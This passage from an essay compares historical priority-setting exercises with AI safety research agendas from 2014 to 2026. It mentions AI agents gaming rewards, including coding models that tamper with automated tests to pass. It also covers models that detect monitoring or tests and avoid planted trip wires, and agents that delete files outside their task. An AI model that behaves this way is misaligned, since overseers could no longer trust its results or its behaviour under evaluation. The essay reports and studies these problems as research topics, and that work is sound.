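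In 1988, a reviewer for a leading conference rejected the group's first results. The reviewer wrote that a statistical approach had been proposed as early as 1949, but that the field had universally recognised it as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Church and Liberman (2021) report in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that very few papers at the field's main conferences were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were a decade later.

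This makes it doubtful that ALPAC delayed good machine translation by twenty years. If the government had kept paying the same researchers, most of them would probably have gone on writing rules, and the experts who reviewed their proposals would have turned down the approach that worked. But a larger field might have had room for a few eccentrics, and someone might have started collecting bilingual text earlier. We can't tell from the history which would have happened, but we do know that IBM's group succeeded with company money when nearly all the specialists opposed its method.

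The committee was plainly wrong on one point, which was that it saw no unmet need for translation. It judged need by what people were already buying. It knew of a programme that supplied free translations and faced five times more demand than it could meet, but dismissed this by arguing that demand for almost any free good is insatiable. That demand became the market for machine translation once translating a page cost almost nothing. The quality of machine translation has since caught up too. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), evaluators placed human translations in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

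ALPAC was a committee that took evidence for many months, but in Britain the Science Research Council based its decisions about AI partly on the judgement of one man, the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill. He described his 1973 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a layman's view formed after two months of reading and discussion.

### Recombinant DNA at Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria. According to *Trust in Science*, they worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and sequences from cancer-causing viruses, because nobody could predict how the new combinations would behave. Many of these researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

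In 1974, a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause in some experiments until an international meeting could consider the risks. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Five organisers, including Berg, drafted the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. A small group therefore chose the words, as with other consensus statements, but the meeting was about how to do research safely rather than which research to do.

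*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles the participants agreed on: researchers should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and its strictness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants then sorted experiments by risk and assigned each class to one of four levels of physical containment. They also wanted researchers to use biological barriers, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and advised against doing the most dangerous experiments with the facilities then available.

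The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this advice in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. The recommendation on biological barriers also set a small research agenda. Hardly any suitable bacteria existed in 1975, but within about a year the microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues had bred a strain of *E. coli* that could not live without nutrients supplied in the lab. This was a good problem for a committee to set, because everyone agreed what a solution would look like and anyone could test whether the bacteria died without those nutrients.

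South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) describes how the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Many participants were worried about weapons, but the organisers feared an alarmist reaction and said the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered the issue. The Soviet Union had signed the convention but was secretly building a very large weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. Biologists at Asilomar could hardly have stopped it, but anyone who took the meeting's report as a full account of the dangers of recombinant DNA would have missed the danger of deliberate misuse. The organisers also excluded the ethics of altering human genes.

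The institutes began relaxing the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment, mainly because the evidence had improved. Specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* would not cause an epidemic just because it carried foreign DNA. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into such bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that they were far less infectious than the virus itself.

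Some biologists later concluded that the original rules had been excessive. The rules did hinder some researchers, such as those who studied tumour viruses and had to wait or compete for scarce high-containment laboratories. But guarding against the risk may still have been reasonable when nobody knew how small it was. The better criticism is that funders could have given first priority in 1975 to the fairly simple experiments that later allowed the rules to be relaxed.

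Asilomar may also be hard to repeat. In 1975 most people who could do the experiments worked in universities and knew each other. After the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made it easier for American universities to own patents on publicly funded inventions, venture capital poured into biotechnology. According to the South Seattle Emerald, researchers then became reluctant to discuss their work openly because a competitor might reach the same result first.

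### Astronomy's decadal surveys

About every ten years, the US government agencies that fund astronomy ask the National Academies to rank what they should build next. A survey committee of around twenty people appoints panels for different branches of astronomy, and astronomers send in hundreds of short papers arguing for scientific questions and projects. The main committee combines the panels' recommendations into one list, usually with separate rankings for large and medium-sized projects. Agencies and Congress take the list seriously, partly because astronomers generally defend it afterwards even when their own project has lost.

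Every project that came top of the large category between 1972 and 2010 has been built.

| Survey | Top-ranked large project | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Very Large Array, a radio telescope | In full operation from 1980 |
| 1982 | An X-ray observatory | Launched in 1999 as Chandra |
| 1991 | An infrared space telescope | Launched in 2003 as Spitzer |
| 2001 | Next Generation Space Telescope | Launched in 2021 as James Webb |
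| 2010, in space | A wide-field infrared telescope | Assembled by the end of 2025 as Roman |
| 2010, on the ground | A telescope to survey the whole visible sky repeatedly | First images in 2025, as the Rubin Observatory |

This is very high uptake, and the instruments that have operated for some years have all been productive. It is weaker evidence that the surveys can change what astronomers do, because groups of astronomers had been planning most of these projects for years before a survey ranked them. Radio astronomers had proposed the Very Large Array in the 1960s, and a workshop discussed a successor to the Hubble Space Telescope in 1989, twelve years before the survey that ranked the successor first. The surveys chose among mature proposals, and it is hard to know how many would have gone ahead without a survey's endorsement.

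Projects ranked below first place also have a worse record. The 2001 survey ranked a ground-based telescope with a mirror about 30 metres across second and a group of X-ray satellites third. About 25 years later, no American telescope of that size is operating, and NASA never built the satellites.

One reason is that the survey badly underestimated the cost of its first choice, the Next Generation Space Telescope. The estimate was about $1 billion. The telescope, later renamed the James Webb, cost NASA nearly $10 billion, and inflation explains only a small part of the difference. It also launched more than a decade later than astronomers had hoped. The error matters for the ranking because a committee compares what projects would achieve for their price. Nobody asked astronomers to weigh the telescope against everything else $10 billion could buy, though they might well have chosen it anyway.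 Once NASA had spent several billion, cancelling would have meant losing the telescope as well as the money, so other missions waited.

For the 2010 survey, the next committee had an outside contractor estimate costs and technical risks, so it no longer had to rely on figures from a project's own supporters. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. The Roman telescope's budget has also grown to more than double the survey's estimate, partly because NASA changed the design.

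No survey anticipated dark energy. In 1998, two teams measuring the distances of exploding stars found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, when nearly everyone had expected it to be slowing down. The 1991 survey had no item for this, and could hardly have had one. The teams used general-purpose telescopes, including Hubble. In the 2010 survey, dark energy was one of the main arguments for both top-ranked projects. In this case, the surveys did not need to foresee the discovery, because they had backed instruments that astronomers could point at whatever turned out to be interesting.

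The Kepler telescope found more than 2,600 planets, although it had never ranked near the top of a decadal survey. It detected them by the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. NASA's reviewers rejected the proposal four times in the 1990s, largely because they doubted that the measurement was possible. The team kept answering their objections with laboratory tests, and NASA selected the mission in 2001 through a competition for cheaper missions led by individual scientists. Kepler flew because this competition gave astronomers a route to funding outside the survey.

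### Health research

Many medical priority-setting exercises use a method that the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed in the 2000s. The organisers invite experts to propose research questions, often hundreds of them, then merge duplicates. Experts score each question on five criteria: whether research could answer it, whether the result would lead to an effective treatment or programme, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether the benefits would reach poorer people. An expert gives 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 if undecided. The organisers average the answers for each criterion, then average the five results to get a score, which they express out of 100.

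This keeps loud voices from dominating and lets critics see why a question ranked low. But averaging the scores puts long shots at a disadvantage. In an invented example, a proposal for a new kind of vaccine scores 40 for answerability, 50 for effectiveness, 40 for deliverability, 90 for preventing disease and 70 for fairness, an average of 58. A study of how to get an existing treatment to more villages scores 90, 80, 90, 50 and 80, an average of 78. The experts answer yes or no, so the vaccine's 90 for preventing disease means that most of them think it could prevent a lot. Their answers would be the same whether it might save ten thousand lives or ten million.

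The early exercises on childhood pneumonia and diarrhoea tended to rank research on delivering existing treatments above research on new ones. That order may well have been right, since many children were dying for lack of treatments that already worked and the organisers wanted results within about a decade. A funder planning further ahead has more reason to be careful about copying these rankings.

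By 2016, organisers had published about 50 exercises that used the method. That count measures how popular the method was, but not whether researchers took up the priorities or how valuable their findings were.

The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, runs the partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians described earlier. One study compared the partnerships' priorities with registered clinical trials. Drugs made up about a fifth of the treatments in the priorities, but more than a third of those in trials without commercial sponsors and the great majority of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians were more interested in things like physical therapy, psychological treatment and how services work. This is evidence that the partnerships can identify questions that researchers neglect. The study measured the gap before anyone acted on the priorities, so it does not show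 whether acting on them closed it.

Some questions on priority lists have been funded and usefully answered. A partnership on vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their colour, listed the question of how well light therapy works in combination with steroid creams. Britain's public funder of health research then paid for a trial with 517 participants. After nine months, 27% of those who used both treatments reported success on their chosen patch of skin, compared with 17% of those who used the cream alone, although the benefit tended to fade once treatment stopped. We can't calculate a success rate for priority-setting without knowing how many other priorities didn't lead to useful answers.

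### Conservation

Since 2009, William Sutherland and colleagues have run an annual horizon scan for little-known developments that could affect wildlife. Participants propose issues, score them privately for novelty and importance, discuss a shortlist at a meeting and then score again to choose 15. Unlike most agendas, the scan is meant to leave out issues that everyone already considers important.

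In *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland and colleagues reassessed the first 15 issues. They judged that five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Five out of 15 is impressive for issues chosen because few people knew about them.

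The review has the same weaknesses as Japan's surveys. The scanners were largely assessing their own work, the "moderate" category is lenient, and nobody scored the issues that had just missed the list. The review also surveyed 12 conservation organisations and found that their involvement had increased for most issues. This is a weak measure of the scan's uptake, because newspapers and governments had also started paying attention to microplastics in the meantime. Neither part of the review measured whether the scan had made any research happen sooner.

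*Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (2018) also followed up on an earlier exercise, a workshop that reduced 2,291 questions to 100. Jucker and colleagues asked people how relevant each question still was, and counted the review articles on it as a rough guide to research effort. Several questions that respondents considered highly relevant had few reviews. Many of these were about freshwater ecosystems, the influence of social structures on how people treat the environment, and whether conservation measures work.

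So a place on the list did not guarantee attention, even after ten years. This may be because the workshop had no money to give out, or because some questions are neglected for being difficult, and calling them priorities doesn't make them easier. Counting reviews can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether research on the well-studied questions improved conservation.

### Where committees did well and badly

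Committees did best when a field needed to agree on one thing. Astronomers have to share a space telescope, and a government is unlikely to pay billions for one while they disagree about the design. Agreement was therefore useful even if the committee had no special foresight. The choice was also less risky because a good telescope remains useful when the questions change. Neither advantage applies to a field where small groups can pursue different ideas with little money.

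These groups also did well with problems that people already understood, where the experts could rely on experience or run a straightforward test. ALPAC's members could find out what a page of translation cost, and biologists at Asilomar could borrow containment methods from laboratories that handled dangerous germs. The vitiligo partnership asked about treatments that already existed.

Experts were much worse at estimating costs and judging methods that had not yet worked. The 2001 astronomy survey's cost estimate for its top-ranked project was off by several billion dollars. Experts in language processing rejected the statistical approach to translation shortly before it became dominant in their field, and NASA's reviewers repeatedly doubted Kepler. The last two judgements came from reviewers of papers and proposals, not from priority-setting committees, but a committee would have drawn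 its members from much the same people.

Some of the worst omissions came from how the question was set, not from the experts' votes. ALPAC left out commercial users because it took its task to be the needs of the US government. The organisers of Asilomar excluded weapons before the participants arrived. Better voting rules or more rounds of discussion would not have corrected either omission.

The cases also differed in how easily someone could discover a mistake. Under the Asilomar rules, most experiments continued, and within a few years their results showed that the rules could be loosened. After ALPAC, American funders stopped paying for most of the work that might have shown machine translation had become worth another try. Slocum's project at Texas revived only when the German company Siemens began funding it in 1978, and the project delivered a working system six years later.

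## The AI safety agendas of 2014 to 2021 compared with what followed

Between 2014 and 2021, small groups of researchers wrote four documents that were AI safety's nearest equivalents to the decadal surveys in American astronomy. None of the groups polled the field, and other researchers were not obliged to follow the documents. No AI safety committee has ever had as much influence over its field as the decadal surveys have over astronomy. But the documents are specific enough and old enough to check against what followed, and many later writers treated them as guides to what the field should work on.

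### How the four documents were made

The earliest agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, which released it in December 2014 with the notice *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the agenda's six topics, most of them mathematical, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains it and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein looked for topics that were tractable, specific to alignment, risky to delegate to an AI system and "uncrowded". They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because a lively community was already working on it.

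In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) drew on input from attendees. It first appeared in 2015 and was the basis of an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures, which makes it the closest of the four to a consensus statement. But the signatures show less agreement than their number suggests, because signatories endorsed a list that runs from tax policy and autonomous weapons to mathematical proofs about software, without having to rank its items.

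Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote the best known of the four. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, limited themselves to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and chose five problems on which researchers could start experimenting at once. They illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
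- Reward hacking: it earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision it makes about what to throw away.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it uses harsh chemicals in an office because they worked in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues thanked 29 people by name for comments or discussion, but the choice of problems was their own.

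Two of the six, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, helped write a revised and expanded list five years later. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described 12 problems and rated each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. This resembles a priority-setting exercise in form, although the paper's four authors supplied all the ratings. They warned that the ratings showed where one more researcher might help, and that if the whole field followed them, neglected problems would become overcrowded.

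### Hits and misses

The table below lists six directions that had become central to the field by 2026, when Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated a list of priorities from the year before. "Named" means that an agenda included the direction among its recommended problems. "Approached" means that it discussed a related problem, or mentioned the direction only as a neighbouring topic.

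| Direction | 2014 (MIRI) | 2015 (Puerto Rico) | 2016 (Concrete Problems) | 2021 (Unsolved Problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Approached: "inductively learn values from training data" (p. 10) | Approached: "learn or acquire values at runtime" | Named: "direct human feedback as the reward" | Approached: "human approval" as a goal that models may game |
| Interpretability of large models | Absent | Absent | Approached: "Transparency", as a neighbouring topic | Approached: "tools to inspect models" |
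| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named: "screen for potentially hazardous capabilities" |
| Models that recognise they are being tested | Approached: "deceive and mollify the programmers" (p. 5) | Absent | Approached: an agent could "see through" a trap | Named: organisms that "detect when they were being monitored" |
| Misuse safeguards | Absent | Approached: AI "used in cyber-attacks" | Approached: "Abuse", as a neighbouring topic | Named: "detecting malicious uses of ML systems" |
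| Oversight of AI agents | Approached: "amenable to correction" (p. 9) | Named: "meaningful human control" | Named: "Scalable oversight" | Named: "monitor agent behavior for unexpected activity" |

Of the 24 cells, seven are "named", ten "approached" and seven "absent". Some of these ratings are close calls. For instance, Russell and colleagues asked for secure test-beds for systems "at a variety of capability levels", which a lenient judge might count as approaching capability evaluations.

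The number of directions named rises from none in 2014 to one, two and then four in 2021, partly because the later authors had more evidence to work from. By 2021, GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, had learned arithmetic without being explicitly taught it, and Hendrycks and colleagues cited this as a reason to scan models for capabilities their designers hadn't noticed. Recommending this took less foresight than it would have in 2016, but the recommendation was still useful, since such tests did not become routine at the main laboratories until a couple of years later.

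The table is also rather unfair to MIRI. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately looked for topics few people were working on, but the table's rows are directions many people now work on. A low score shows that the field pursued other topics, not that theirs were a bad choice.

Training on human feedback is the clearest match between the agendas and later work. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described an agent that receives its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, because a person's time is expensive. The agent would learn to predict the reward from those few attempts and use its predictions to learn from the rest. They suggested trying this on simple control tasks, then Atari games, then harder tasks such as robot locomotion, with people supplying the rewards. In 2017, two of the six, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, tested a very similar method with four other colleagues.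 People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the agent trained on those predictions in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Developers later used the same approach to turn language models into chatbots. The idea predated the 2016 agenda, which cited a 2014 robotics study that had used human feedback as the reward.

The most surprising miss is that none of the four groups made interpretability one of their main problems, even though Chris Olah, a co-author of Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper, was already working on ways to visualise what neural networks had learned. He later became one of the best-known interpretability researchers. That paper listed the question of what complicated systems are doing under "related problems", next to privacy and fairness.

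"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately left misuse and other neighbouring topics outside its scope, though it called research on all of them urgent and promising. The effect still resembles what happened at Asilomar, where the organisers left out biological weapons. Anyone who took the paper's five problems as an agenda for the whole of AI safety would have prepared for accidents and neglected deliberate harm.

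Early authors rightly worried that a model might recognise when it was being tested, but they had little evidence. Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", weaknesses that designers would plant to catch a misbehaving agent, and noted that a capable agent might avoid them while still doing harm in less obvious ways. Hendrycks and colleagues added examples from outside machine learning: simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while the software was monitoring them, and Volkswagen cars built to evade emissions tests. Their paper recommended tools for finding hidden behaviour, but not experiments on whether a model can tell a test from real use.

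Choosing the rows in hindsight also hides a success. All four groups described some version of reward hacking. Soares and Fallenstein expected agents to seize control of the channel they observe the world through, and Russell and colleagues expected them to manipulate their reward signals. Hendrycks and colleagues could already cite an agent in a boat-racing game that scored well while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Developers now face the problem in practice, because their coding models sometimes pass automated tests by tampering with them.

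### Recommendations that may have faded

A list of what is central in 2026 can only show what the agendas omitted. Finding out whether they also sent researchers in unproductive directions requires checking which of their recommendations lasted. That check needs counts of papers by topic and year, and without them it would be rash to claim that any particular direction shrank. The agendas themselves provide some indirect evidence.

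Side effects are the best candidate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents with a "low impact" on the world, Amodei and colleagues made side effects the first of their five problems, and Taylor et al. (2016), in a second MIRI agenda aimed at machine learning, included the problem too. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

task reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here s₀ is the state of the world when the agent starts, s is the present state, d measures how different the two are, and λ sets how heavily the designer penalises change. Amodei and colleagues explained that this fails because the agent would try to stop all change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the world with what it would have been had the agent done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the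 designer describes the world, so a spinning fan can count as constant change or as no change.

Researchers did study side effects in small simulated worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which an agent must reach a location without putting its surroundings into an irreversible state. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues, rating their 12 problems in 2021, gave unintended consequences, the heading that covers side effects, their highest score for neglectedness and their lowest for tractability. By their definitions, these scores meant that few papers on it appeared consistently at leading conferences and that a large research effort was unlikely to be very fruitful yet. So the direction was still small after several groups had recommended it, and it may never have grown large enough to decline later.

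In 2016 Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems, but five years later it was not among the 12 headings used by Hendrycks and colleagues. They said they were concentrating on problems that remained unsolved, but it is doubtful that anyone had solved this one. A likelier reason is that researchers had turned from robots and game-playing agents, which learn by trial and error, to language models, which learn mostly from existing text and can't cause a physical accident while doing so.

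Both problems could become important again, because AI agents now run commands on real computers and can delete things nobody asked them to touch. One suggestion from 2016 was that a cleaning robot should not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it does not intend to use the water there. Limiting which files and accounts an agent can reach is a similar precaution.

Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, appears in both the short-term and long-term lists of Russell and colleagues. Within about a year, Amodei and colleagues remarked that it was often not feasible for modern machine learning. MIRI's theoretical topics also met an early objection. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the agenda's announcement on the forum LessWrong, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced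 AI existed, and argued that the two would have to evolve together. Soares and Fallenstein had accepted that early work might prove irrelevant, but thought that making no preparations was much riskier. In 2024 MIRI announced that it was shifting its focus from technical research to policy and public communication.

### The 2015 grants and other uptake

The Puerto Rico document is the only one of the four with a sizeable grant programme attached. In 2015 Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. FLI planned to award about $6 million of this in a first round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then contributed $1,186,000. FLI received almost 300 proposals and, after an expert review, announced that it planned to divide about $7 million among 37 teams over three years (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners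 are…*).

Most of the grants were small. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) put the largest at about $1.5 million, which leaves the other 36 teams an average of roughly $150,000 each, or $50,000 a year. The projects Engadget mentions include teaching AI systems to learn people's preferences from their body language, building a system that can explain its decisions, and keeping intelligent weapons under human control.

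The programme gave $49,310 to AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future of AI. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The programme's support for Christiano, which the 2016 paper acknowledges as an FLI grant, was more consequential. He co-wrote that paper, the field's next major agenda, and probably did more than any of his co-authors to develop training on human feedback.

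It also helped a funder find staff. Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the priorities, helped FLI run the competition and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI. His appointment may have mattered more than any single project, but the document's influence is harder to isolate because he helped to direct later grants as well as the first ones.

It is much less clear whether the grants led to research that would not have happened otherwise. The winning projects covered computer science, law, policy and economics, as the priorities did, but a list that broad would match almost any sensible set of winners. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) shows how easily work can be matched to the 2015 priorities, since it presents many of its own research directions as approaches to those broader priorities. Open Philanthropy published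 an update when the projects had run for a year and a half, which is too soon to tell which lines of research will matter. A better test would be whether the strongest of the roughly 260 teams FLI rejected went on to do much the same work with other money, in which case the grants changed little.

The two later papers had no grant programme, and most of the evidence of their uptake is in how later publications discuss them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls the 2016 paper a landmark and works through its five problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the 2016 and 2021 lists to introduce AI safety. The papers clearly gave researchers a shared vocabulary, but that doesn't show how many researchers changed what they worked on.

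### Authors who carried out their own agenda

The 2016 paper has a good record because its authors were unusually well placed to make its predictions come true. Synthesis AI notes that Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, now one of the leading AI laboratories. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped lead the work behind ChatGPT, and Christiano ran a team there that worked on aligning language models. They might well have done the same research and hired the same colleagues even if they had never written the paper.

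One way to separate the document's influence from that of its authors is to compare the topics it listed with what they worked on afterward. Side effects were on the list, but none of the six authors became known mainly for working on them, and the topic stayed small. Olah kept working on interpretability, which was not on the list, and it became central. Christiano and Amodei pursued human feedback, which was on the list, with great success. In these three cases, the authors' later work predicts the outcome better than their recommendations do.

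One exception to the pattern is that Amodei also co-wrote a 2019 set of test environments for safe exploration, yet the topic was still missing from the 2021 list. Good researchers also tend to choose problems on which they expect to make progress, so research on side effects may have stayed small because the problem was hard, not because no prominent author took it up. The comparison also misses people who entered the field because they had read the paper, which could be the paper's largest effect. A survey asking researchers who joined between 2016 and 2020 what drew them in could partly measure this, though the paper's later fame would bias their memories.

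Amodei and colleagues were right that human feedback, reward hacking and oversight were problems worth working on, regardless of who did the work afterwards. But they were also the people most likely to follow their own list, so their record is better evidence of foresight than of influence. It can't show that a field does better by following such a list.

### Whether the 2016 categories fit real accidents

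In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object that the list misdescribes how AI systems fail in practice. For three of the five problems, they found real cases that seemed to fit and examined what had gone wrong.

Their example for safe exploration was self-driving cars, whose makers collect data by testing on public roads. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too much. In both cases, people failed to use the kind of human safeguard that a technical researcher might propose.

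Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is a lawsuit against Netflix, which had released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations. They argue that companies sometimes know about such harms and accept them, so it is misleading to treat side effects as something a well-meaning designer failed to foresee. Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre had spent $62 million. Privacy laws blocked access to patients' records, so Watson learned from published guidelines and studies instead. When doctors revised lung cancer treatment after a trial of a new drug that included only four lung cancer patients, Watson's advice did not change. Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should start from real incidents and consider engineering practice and everyone affected, as well as the designer's intentions.

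Part of the reply to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" is that it tested Amodei and colleagues' list selectively. It left out reward hacking and distributional shift, though the Tesla crash is a fairly good example of distributional shift, because the car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. It also used only one or two cases for each category, which can show that a category is incomplete but not how often it fits. The paper grants that the existing vocabulary "captures a range of the encountered issues". The Netflix case arguably belongs under privacy, which Amodei and colleagues had explicitly set aside as a separate topic.

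Amodei and colleagues also wanted to find problems that machine learning researchers could work on, and a problem can be worth solving even if it causes only a minority of today's accidents. All of Raji and Dobbe's cases predate chatbots, and reward hacking has become much more common since then.

But this reply justifies the list only as a programme for technical researchers. A funder who wanted to prevent deaths like the one in Tempe would have needed to support research on how companies supervise test drivers and why people stop paying attention to automated systems. The Puerto Rico document came closer, with its questions about when a person should take over from an automated vehicle. The shorter, more experimental 2016 list became far better known as a description of AI safety, and it contained nothing on either subject.

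## The AI safety consensus exercises of 2025 and 2026

Small groups wrote the four early agendas, but larger exercises in 2025 and 2026 tried to collect the judgement of the wider field. Singapore hosted a conference each year, and each conference produced a consensus statement. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which research areas deserved funding. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi survey on which AI risks are worst. Nobody can calculate a hit rate for any of these exercises yet, but the organisers described their methods in enough detail to show how much the results depend on those methods.

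The exercises are not fully independent, because they drew on some of the same sources. Song and colleagues built the first Singapore statement from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and from 13 other agendas and frameworks. O'Brien and colleagues started their list of research areas from one of these 13, an overview of open problems in language model safety by Usman Anwar and others. Saeri and colleagues took the 24 risks in their Delphi from another, a catalogue of AI risks by Peter Slattery and others. These shared sources may partly explain any agreement among the results.

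### How the Singapore Consensus came about

People from 11 countries attended the 2025 conference on 26 April and commented on a draft that the planning committee had already written. The writers then revised it to bring out points of broad consensus. The organisers followed much the same procedure in 2026, with a steering committee of 14, three lead writers and participants from 13 countries. The 2026 meeting was on 18 and 19 May, and the second edition is dated July.

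This order of work gives the drafters a large advantage. The committee had chosen the categories and most of the topics before participants saw the text. Any research direction missing from the earlier agendas would be added only if a participant raised it in a comment.

Neither edition ranks research directions. O'Brien and colleagues cited the lack of a ranking in the 2025 edition and similar overviews as a reason for running their own survey. The 2026 writers came closer by calling three groups of priorities critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling models that resist oversight. They also sorted the directions that experts considered most urgent into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety. But those areas contain about 35 directions, some overlapping, in no stated order of merit, so a funder with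 money for only five would need another way to choose.

It is also hard to tell how much the participants disagreed. Both editions' accounts of the process describe rounds of comments but mention no vote or procedure for recording objections. The 2026 summary reports "a high level of expert agreement" without explaining how agreement was measured. The 2025 participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as MIRI. It would be surprising if they all agreed about where the next million dollars should go, and a list this long didn't require them to agree on that.

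Both editions single out "areas of mutual interest", where rival companies or countries would lose little by sharing results, much as Boeing and Airbus compete but collaborate on safety information. One example from 2026 is a shared filter for removing bioweapon protocols from the text that models learn from. Looking for such areas is a sensible way to find work that rivals can do together, but it doesn't identify the most valuable or neglected work, some of which companies may prefer to keep to themselves.

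### What changed between the editions

The most visible change in 2026 was the addition of a fourth main area, societal resilience, to risk assessment, development and control. It covers preparing society for failures and misuse that developers have not prevented, for example by fixing vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Song and colleagues had already included sections on societal resilience and on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem in their chapter on control. In 2026 these subjects had their own chapter, which added incident response and infrastructure for AI agents. In 2025, resilience mainly meant helping society's infrastructure adapt to the changes AI would bring, while in 2026 it meant coping when something goes wrong. Metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable, had a separate section in 2025 but not in 2026.

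The 2026 writers say they were responding to events. They justify the new area by citing a growing number of incidents, and they open the chapters on risk assessment and development with what had happened since the first conference. Anthropic had reported that somebody used its model for largely automated cyberattacks, chatbots had played a part in suicides, and the number of realistic AI-made videos that appear to show child sexual abuse was estimated to have risen by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025.

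An agenda should change when the evidence does, but research often takes years, and researchers who start after the incidents will often deliver results after much of the harm has happened. Earlier signs were sometimes available. The 2026 edition cites an analysis of a forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists covered the subject. Someone monitoring the forum could have noticed this without a conference.

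The second edition also reports a broad expectation that hacking ability on the level of Anthropic's Mythos model will spread, partly through open models, and cause disruption within months. This forecast is specific enough to check. The edition also warns that a major biological attack with AI's help "may be possible within months or years", which would be hard to refute whatever happens.

They think that existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents, but that companies failed to apply them. On child safety, they describe the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as standards and adoption. They also ask, as a research question, what happens inside organisations that leave out known safeguards. But if they are right, there is a limit to what any research agenda could achieve, and some of the quickest gains would come from stronger incentives to use existing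 safeguards.

### The 2025 survey of research areas

O'Brien and colleagues produced a ranking of 105 research areas in 20 categories, a list they had refined with about 15 experts. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers that the team had picked as examples of an area. Fifty-three responded, about one in ten. Each chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them once, without seeing anyone else's answers, so this was an ordinary poll and not a Delphi. It yielded 546 assessments, about five for each area.

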